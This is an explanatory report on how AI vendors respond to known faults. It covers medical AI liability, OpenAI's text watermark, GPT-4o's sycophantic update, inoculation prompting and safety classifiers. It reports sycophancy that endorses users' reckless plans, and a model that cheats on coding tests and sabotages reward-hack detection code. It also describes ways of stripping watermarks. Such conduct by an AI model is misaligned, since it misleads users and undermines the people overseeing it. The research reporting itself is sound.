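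The harm therefore comes largely from paying physicians to use AI when it doesn't help. Luan and colleagues suggest combining rules on accuracy with changes to reimbursement, guidelines on use, or monitoring. Liability can also offset the reward. If a physician earns $20 for each use and the tool is wrong for 25% of disadvantaged patients, a liability of $80 for each wrong recommendation the physician follows exactly cancels the incentive. The physician then uses the tool on this group as if they cared only about patients.

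### Which assumptions drive the results

Luan and colleagues' work is theoretical and doesn't measure what physicians or vendors did after section 92.210 took effect. Whether liability would lead to fixes in practice depends heavily on whether several of the work's assumptions hold.

The proofs about how the company responds to liability require the disadvantaged group to be at least about 41% as large as the advantaged group, and its κ to be less than three times as high. A comparison between women and men could meet these conditions, but many racial comparisons could not. In the 2019 audit of Optum's score, for example, there were only 14% as many Black patients as White ones. The group in the simplified illustration doesn't meet them either, because it is a fifth the size and has three times the cost. For some group sizes, Luan and colleagues found that a high liability leads the company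 to serve only the advantaged group, although this doesn't happen if the company can also set its price.

The company also has to earn money from each use. Some companies do, such as RadNet, an imaging chain that charged patients $60 for an AI reading of a mammogram and later cut the price to $40. But Epic charges nothing extra for its sepsis model, so Epic loses no fees if doctors stop using the model for some patients. Liability would push a company like Epic to improve a model only if hospitals complained or threatened to leave, and changing record systems because of one bad score would be drastic.

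In the model, the physician knows from experience how accurate the tool is for each group. Real clinicians rarely have that information. A physician who can't tell a 72% accurate tool from an 80% accurate one won't use the better one more, so the company gains nothing by improving it. For liability to work through buyers' choices, buyers need the information that model cards were supposed to provide, but ONC has removed that source and left the liability in place.

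The sudden switch to equal accuracy depends on the model's assumption that liability applies in full to any unequal tool and disappears when accuracy is exactly equal. Section 92.210 instead requires reasonable efforts, so a hospital might comply by testing a tool and adding a safeguard for the group the tool serves less well. For example, NICE asked for dermatologists to review DERM's results on dark skin. Such a safeguard would protect patients but put less pressure on the vendor to improve the tool.

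The cost of accuracy also depends on the fault being fixed. The model assumes a high cost (κ) for disadvantaged patients, which fits melanoma on dark skin, where confirmed images are scarce, but not Optum's score, where a new label removed much of the bias. When a fix costs so little, a company has little reason to equalize the tool's performance by making it worse for one group, and even a modest liability might be enough to prompt the fix.

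Making vendors liable would remove the physician's reason to avoid AI for disadvantaged patients, and it would also affect vendors that charge a flat fee. Some vendors might withdraw a tool or restrict which patients it is for, particularly if the disadvantaged group is small and expensive to serve. Hospitals could achieve part of the same effect without a new law by signing contracts that require the vendor to cover their losses if a bias it knew about and didn't fix leads to a penalty.

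## A text watermark that OpenAI built and did not release

For roughly three years OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a working way to mark its models' text but did not release it. The fault here is that readers, such as teachers grading essays, often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote something. The fix is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. OpenAI needed neither hospital records nor FDA clearance to use it, so the delay has fewer possible explanations than in the medical cases.

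### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each token is to come next, then picks one partly at random. After "the road was wet and", the words "slippery" and "slick" might be equally likely, and few readers would care which one the model picked. A text watermark is a pattern hidden in choices like this one.

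In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the design that is easiest to follow, which Adobe explains on its customer site. A secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary splits into a green list and a red list, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose green words. The split changes at every step, so the model doesn't favor any one word throughout. Anyone with the key can redo the splits and count the green words.

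Suppose each list is half the vocabulary and each split depends on the previous four words. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, like the heads in 200 coin tosses. If the boost makes the model choose green 65% of the time, 200 of its words will include about 130 green ones. A person would reach 130 by luck only about once in 75,000 passages. A detector that flags every passage with at least 117 green words would catch about 98% of the model's passages and wrongly flag about 1% of human passages.

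A watermark is much harder to detect in a short passage. In 40 words, 65% is only 26 green words, and a person will use at least that many by chance about one time in 25.

Editing also removes more of the signal than one might expect, because a word keeps its signal only if it and the four words before it all survive. If someone replaces 50 of the 200 words at random, about 24% of the words keep their signal. The green count drops to about 107, and the detector will catch only about one such passage in ten.

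Google uses a different design, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, adopted it more recently. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces the design to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI. The model's probabilities stay the same, but the key and the preceding words determine the random number used to choose each word. Over many sentences, "slick" appears as often as it would without the watermark. In both designs, the mark is weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a sum, a book title or most computer code.

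### What OpenAI had by 2024

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's tool in August 2024. According to The Decoder's (2024) summary of the investigation, people at OpenAI had discussed the project for about two years, the tool had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". Search Engine Journal reports that internal documents called the tool "99.9% effective". *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector*, a newsletter item, adds that this figure applied when ChatGPT had written enough new text. OpenAI did not publish the test behind the figure, so outsiders can't tell how long the passages were or how many false alarms the test allowed.

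The watermark was far better than the detector OpenAI released in January 2023, which worked without a watermark. According to Digital Trends, that detector recognized only 26% of AI text and wrongly labeled 9% of human text as AI-written, and OpenAI withdrew it later that year.

OpenAI commissioned two surveys in April 2023. In one, people around the world supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, which Willison (2024) quotes. In the other, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not, and 69% thought detection would lead to false accusations.

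A watermark would most benefit teachers, editors and other readers, while some people who pay for ChatGPT would rather nobody knew they used it. This split resembles the one between hospitals and patients.

OpenAI gave its own reasons on August 4, 2024, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the method "highly accurate" and said that it withstood local changes such as paraphrasing. But translating the text or having another model reword it could defeat the watermark. So could asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters, presumably because the detector would then be working from different preceding words than the model had. OpenAI also said that the watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for people whose first language isn't English, and that even a low error rate would produce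 many false positives across a large volume of text. It said it was putting images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier, and it did not mention losing users.

### Which of the reasons hold up

OpenAI's later tests confirm that easy removal is a real weakness. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that changing a quarter of the words in text marked with the company's 2026 watermark cut detection to 17%. Easy removal also makes the watermark a weaker fix than "99.9% effective" suggests. It would catch a student who hands in ChatGPT's answer unchanged, but probably not a propagandist who runs everything through a second model first.

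A watermark can be worth having even if only careless people leave it in place. Brookings argues that the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most content from popular models remains identifiable. OpenAI seems to have accepted that argument for images. In early 2024 it began attaching signed metadata to pictures from its image generator, although taking a screenshot removes it. Easy removal therefore can't by itself have decided OpenAI against releasing the text watermark, though signed metadata does have the advantage of producing no false positives.

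The concern about non-native English writers applies mainly to those who used a model for translation or polishing and whose school or employer treats that as cheating. A watermark detector checks for the key's pattern and ignores style, so it is not especially likely to mistake a foreign student's own English for a model's. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, whereas light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected. EU law exempts text that a model has only proofread from its marking requirement, but Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's watermark has no such exemption.

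False accusations are a serious problem too. At a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 essays by honest students would wrongly flag about 100 of them. In the 200-word example, raising the cutoff from 117 green words to 130 would nearly eliminate these mistakes, but the detector would then catch only about half of the marked passages. With longer essays, the detector can catch more of the marked text without wrongly flagging more students.

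OpenAI could have reduced both of these risks by marking the text and letting only a few trusted organizations run the detector, which is what it eventually did. Nothing technical seems to have ruled that out in 2023. A restricted detector would have done less to keep users who disliked the watermark itself, so fear of losing them is probably the best explanation for why OpenAI didn't release even a limited version. This is an inference, and the survey behind that fear measured only what people said they would do. The people who said they would "use it less" also include many who would never have left.

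People at OpenAI built the tool and argued about it for two years, so the explanation that a fix was nobody's job does not fit this case.

### Why Google went ahead

Google put its own watermark, SynthID, into its live Gemini chatbot and released the text version as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026). Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, published the method in *Nature* in 2024. To test whether the watermark made answers worse, the lab had given some Gemini users a watermarked model and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with everyone else's, across nearly 20 million responses. According to Anthropic's summary, neither the ratings nor a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side showed a statistically significant difference.

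This is strong evidence about quality, but OpenAI had not given quality as a reason for not releasing its watermark. Google's experiment also couldn't settle the question in OpenAI's survey, because users' ratings of an answer's quality don't show whether they would leave if they learned that the text carried a hidden watermark.

Neither a more efficient method nor a promise made by only one company explains why Anthropic uses a text watermark and OpenAI didn't release its own. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID, says the watermark needs no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, and OpenAI's tool was reportedly just as ready to switch on. Columbia Journalism Review notes that both companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on the subject in 2023.

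Market position may matter more. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product and the best-known chatbot, and many of its users were students. Google made most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose if some users left Gemini. It also owned a search engine, which gave it other reasons to want AI text to be identifiable. But no public document shows that Google reasoned this way.

Google's watermark also attracted less attention. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) says many people were upset about Anthropic's text watermark even though Google had apparently been doing something similar. OpenAI may have overestimated how many users would notice, or it may have been right that they would once a newspaper had reported its plans.

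### What the law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the EU market, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). The marking has to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" (the Act, quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026), so a watermark that fails after heavy editing may still comply.

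California's law also took effect in August 2026. It requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users to mark images, video and audio and to offer the public a detection tool. It doesn't cover text. Indicator, a publication on online deception, looked at thirteen companies after the law took effect and concluded that their detection tools needed work.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced its support for the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content. In early September, its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, still listed watermarks only for images and audio. OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on October 5.

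| OpenAI output | Mark | In use from | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Signed metadata, later also SynthID | Early 2024; SynthID from May 2026 | Anyone, on OpenAI's website |
| Audio | SynthID | July 2026 | Anyone, on OpenAI's website |
| Video from Sora | Signed metadata and a visible watermark | Before May 2026 | Anyone can see the visible mark |
| Text | textGrain | October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

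The dates for images, audio and video come from OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI was marking all three before either law applied.

For text, OpenAI has done little beyond what the law requires. Rijo reports that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, were to start watermarking eligible users' text in the EU within weeks of the announcement. Elsewhere ChatGPT's text stays unmarked, although business customers using OpenAI's programming interface can turn the watermark on in any country. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (around 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones. It found the watermark substantially less often in mathematics passages.

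The pattern fits the view that vendors fix what regulators ask about. It doesn't show which of OpenAI's earlier reasons mattered most, because a legal duty applies whether or not those reasons were good.

### Whether a duty on every vendor removes the fear

Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each, and 5% of users would switch to avoid a watermark. If one company marks its text and the other doesn't, the first loses 500,000 users to the second. If both mark their text, those users gain nothing by switching. Each company might be willing to mark its text but still wait for the other to go first. A law that binds both removes that problem.

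In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark new Claude models' text worldwide, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off. ChatGPT's text had no watermark at the time, so Anthropic was close to the position that OpenAI's survey had described, and its decision is a partial test of how large the problem is.

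Dozens of people posted that they had canceled their subscriptions, Slashdot reports, quoting Business Insider. One, who worked in public policy, was moving to Cursor, a coding tool, and Grok, a rival chatbot. But Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Anthropic said this within days of the announcement, and it had an interest in playing down losses. Many of its customers are businesses, which may care less about a watermark than students do. Still, a loss near 30% would have been hard to miss, so OpenAI's survey probably exaggerated the danger.

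The EU's duty removes the remaining fear only where it covers every product that users might switch to. An American who objects to Claude's watermark can use ChatGPT, which doesn't mark text in the US by default. Someone with the right equipment can download an open model and run it without a watermark. These gaps matter most for people determined to hide their use of AI, who would probably have evaded a watermark anyway.

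The law has been less successful at giving readers a way to check text for watermarks. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web, citing missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic has also limited access to its detector but plans to expand it. Even with open access, readers would have a lot of work to do, because each company's detector recognizes only its own key. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of a hundred companies that run the same open model, each with its own key. A reader may have to try a hundred detectors to check one text. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

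## Flattery in GPT-4o: a published fault with no release test

OpenAI probably held back its text watermark for fear of losing users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, largely because users liked the new version, but withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They had published tests for it years earlier, but OpenAI's release process didn't include one.

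### What researchers had measured by 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. They asked each assistant to comment on a poem, an argument or a math solution, then asked again after adding a line such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this". The comments became warmer or harsher to match the added line, although the work itself was the same.

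The assistants also deferred to users on factual questions. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could reduce accuracy by up to 27%, though GPT-4 was affected least. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

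The team put its questions and code online, so OpenAI could easily have run the same tests on any later model. Such tests can give a company grounds to delay a release, though they don't repair the model. The team also tried a simple repair by telling the scoring model used in training that the user wanted the truth. This made answers less sycophantic, but the team tried it only on Anthropic's own models, so the case for the repair is weaker than the case for the tests.

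### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Companies commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The company then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To find out what people reward in an answer, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

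Training can greatly enlarge a small bias. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one with probability p = 0.56. A standard preference model learns to score it higher by:

r = ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ 0.24

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(r/β), where r is the extra reward that answer earns over the alternative. If r is about 0.24 and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 11, so a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often will now give the agreeable one about 92% of the time.

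Real preference models have the same weakness. The team tested Anthropic's preference model on prompts in which the user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more ratings from non-experts may not solve the problem.

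But preference training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and optimizing for the preference model's scores reduced some kinds of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through every stage of training. Instruction tuning, the second stage, teaches a model to imitate example answers. The table gives the range across the three models.

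| Sycophantic behavior | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user in personal matters | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

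Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. However, many of the example answers came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so human approval may have shaped the small models indirectly.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta also found a weaker signal than the usual account implies. They graded answers in three sets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 points, and the user was often right. When users made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, but a 2-point disadvantage in a set that the researchers describe as designed to study diverse values.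 A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is closer to a Chatbot Arena vote than to a judgment in the diverse-values set.

These results mean that removing user ratings wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. But the ratings could still be to blame for the April update, which made a model already in use noticeably worse.

### How OpenAI decided to release the update

OpenAI published two accounts within a week of the withdrawal. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

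A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make a model flatter users. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 25% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.25 to 6.75. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. OpenAI called the winning version HH internally, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four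 employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

The main objection came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI says some expert testers felt its behavior was "slightly" off, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. In the Times's stronger account, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

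OpenAI had no sycophancy score to compare with the A/B results. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The people whose job was to notice this fault did notice it, but their judgment couldn't stop a release when the metrics were favorable.

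The company finished rolling out HH on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had decided to reverse course, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems of behavior and personality as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
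- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Why a test of approval misses flattery

An A/B test works well for detecting faults that annoy people. If a new version crashes or gives useless answers, users rate it lower or leave. Flattery pleases the person who receives it, and any harm usually comes later, outside the chat.

Suppose two versions each give 100,000 answers, and users give a thumbs-up to 70,000 from the old version and 74,000 from the new one. In each set, 500 answers go to people describing a reckless plan, such as quitting a job to follow a hunch. The old version questions most of these plans and gets 150 thumbs-up, while the new one endorses nearly all of them and gets 430. The new version's 500 worst answers therefore account for 280 of its 4,000-vote lead. Testing it on ten times as many people would only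 make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

Return visits have the same problem, because people may come back to a chatbot out of dependence as well as because it is useful. The Times describes a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, but it suggests that a rise in daily use is poor evidence that users are better off.

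The public reaction was very different from the A/B result. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". An A/B test averages over all users, so it can hide strong dislike among a minority. People may also enjoy compliments at first but tire of them with repetition, or trust praise less once they see that everybody gets it.

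A sycophancy test avoids the problem by leaving users' approval out of the score. The tester submits the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as somebody else's, and measures how much the feedback changes. Sharma and colleagues published almost exactly this test in 2023, and it would have had a good chance of detecting HH's sycophancy.

A different sycophancy test might have missed the flattery. During training, Tülu 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied, became less likely to drop correct answers under pressure (from 59% to 46%) but more likely to validate users or fail to challenge them in personal matters (from 48% to 74%). A company that ran only the first test would have concluded that training was reducing sycophancy.

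### What is known about engagement, and what is alleged

The best public evidence of how much weight OpenAI gave to engagement comes from its own posts and from what employees told the Times. OpenAI has confirmed that it looked at usage patterns in A/B tests and released the update because of positive signals from users. The Times reports that by April 2025 the rate of daily or weekly return visits had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

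The commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees, and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

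Several states have since gone further, alleging in court that OpenAI made its models sycophantic on purpose. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, calls sycophancy "a design feature" and accuses the company of exploiting users to raise its market value. Eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that those suits cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

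These are allegations, and some of the evidence for them was already public. PPC Land notes that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 post about the update. That post supports the claim that OpenAI relied too heavily on users' approval, but not that anyone meant to build a flattering model. OpenAI says the behavior was unintended, and its explanation that several changes combined to cause it is plausible. But a company that selects versions partly by how often people return may produce a flattering model without intending to.

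Private plaintiffs make more serious claims. In February, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation is at an early stage, as the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August.

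Internal records may show what OpenAI intended. On June 12, 2026, 42 state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said that ChatGPT now gives more protection to minors and people in difficulty, and directs them to real-world help.

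### Where sycophancy stands in 2026

Current models still agree too readily, and information about the user can make this worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, counting an answer as a failure only if it went along with something that called for correction. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had said in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

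Meta has published the code for its test, and Anthropic's researchers published theirs in 2023. But scores from different studies can't be used to rank companies, because the studies use different definitions of sycophancy and different AI judges to grade the answers. Informal evidence also conflicts. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's own five informal tests suggested otherwise.

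OpenAI has announced fixes that include giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, changing its training methods and instructing its models to avoid flattery. Researchers have proposed changing the training data. Yang and colleagues recommend screening the example answers that models learn to imitate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement when users need correcting.

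Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

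### Whether tests, publicity or lawsuits made the difference

The existence of inexpensive sycophancy tests was not enough to ensure that OpenAI used one before releasing HH. Anthropic had developed an evaluation in 2022, according to the Times, and Sharma and colleagues' tests had been public for about 18 months by the time of the release. OpenAI was working on its own evaluations, but they weren't ready to use in a release decision.

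Publicity seems to have put the most pressure on OpenAI to add the tests. Within a week of users' complaints, the company promised to add them, and the Times reports that the episode led it to speed up work it had already begun. Lawsuits came too late to explain that promise. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued on August 26, 2025, nearly four months after the promise and about three weeks after the release of GPT-5. Litigation may still have influenced later safeguards. After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its protections could "degrade" in long conversations.

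Publicity was much less effective against milder flattery. In April, OpenAI restored a version known internally as GG, one of the versions that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. GG drew far less ridicule than HH, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it.

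## Which published alignment techniques AI companies have taken up

OpenAI was late to adopt sycophancy tests, which are one of many methods that alignment researchers have published. An alignment technique is a training, testing or monitoring method meant to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. The companies that build the largest models employ many of the people who invent these techniques, so ignorance is a less likely obstacle than it was for medical developers. Customers also don't have to install anything, because when a company changes how it trains a model, everyone who uses the model gets the change.

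Much of this research is about reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training or on a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever the code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program, or by looking up the answers the tests expect and writing a program that prints them.

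### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting limits what a model learns from a reward for cheating. During training, the developer adds a line to the prompt that asks for the shortcut or says it is acceptable, then removes the line after deployment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that passed only the supplied tests, using a prompt that asked for such code. Across four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behavior and kept most of the intended skills.

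In a second paper from the same month, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but went back to English once they removed the instruction. The instruction already made the model answer in Spanish, so training put little pressure on it to do so by default.

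The same reasoning applies to cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of coding tasks normally and on 80% when the prompt allows it, and the rewards push it toward cheating every time. Training then raises the rate by 95 points without the permission, but by only 20 with it. If half of that 20-point increase remains when the permission is removed, the trained model will cheat on 15% of ordinary tasks instead of all of them.

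This suggests that a developer can choose the wording with little compute, by trying several prompts on the model before training and keeping the one that brings out the most cheating. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training worked better when used in training.

The experiment closest to commercial practice appears in Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those cheats. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When the researchers stated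 in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, this wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks.

The technique mostly stops cheating from spreading into worse conduct. It doesn't make the model solve the coding tasks honestly, so a customer who wants working software needs another fix.

The suppressed behavior can also come back. *Inoculation Prompting* describes a model trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without special instructions, but telling it "You are evil" easily brought back the malicious behavior. Telling it that it writes insecure code partly brought the behavior back, and even an instruction about secure code had an effect. The last result is a problem for companies that sell coding assistants, because their standing instructions will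 naturally mention code.

Finding a prompt that works may get harder as models get better at refusing. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes an alternative, reports that the usual prompts often failed to bring out the bad behavior, perhaps because the model rejected harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

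Anthropic said in 2025 that it was already using inoculation prompting to train Claude. That is about as fast as uptake can be, which is consistent with the technique needing only a sentence of text and some testing. It also helped that Anthropic's researchers had run the experiment on the company's own training tasks, so nobody had to transfer the result from a university to a product team. It is harder to establish whether other large developers use the technique, because they rarely publish their training prompts.

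### Filters on questions and answers

Safety classifiers cost more, and users can notice them. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the user's message, the chatbot's answer, or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous, without changing the chatbot itself. Classifiers matter because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

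Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations. The team wrote a list of permitted kinds of content, such as ordinary chemistry questions, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model then produced many example conversations of each kind, and the team trained the classifiers on those. One classifier checked the user's message, and another read the answer as the chatbot wrote it and could stop it partway.

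On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%, which would add almost $24 million a year for a company that spends $100 million. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or 380 more refusals per 100,000 requests.

The next version needed much less computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a small classifier that first checks the chatbot's internal activity, the numbers it already computes while writing, and so adds almost no computing. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. The system added about 1% to computing and refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

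Anthropic put classifiers of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the cheaper version was available, and aimed them narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent with a similar arrangement for biology, in which a fast filter picks out relevant conversations and a slower model judges them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on safeguards that run while the model is in use.

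A cost of 24% therefore didn't stop these companies from adopting protections, at least against the most alarming misuse. All of them had already said they would add protections once a model could help someone build a weapon, and a company whose chatbot did so would take much of the blame. By contrast, patients harmed by a poor sepsis alarm can seldom trace the harm to its vendor.

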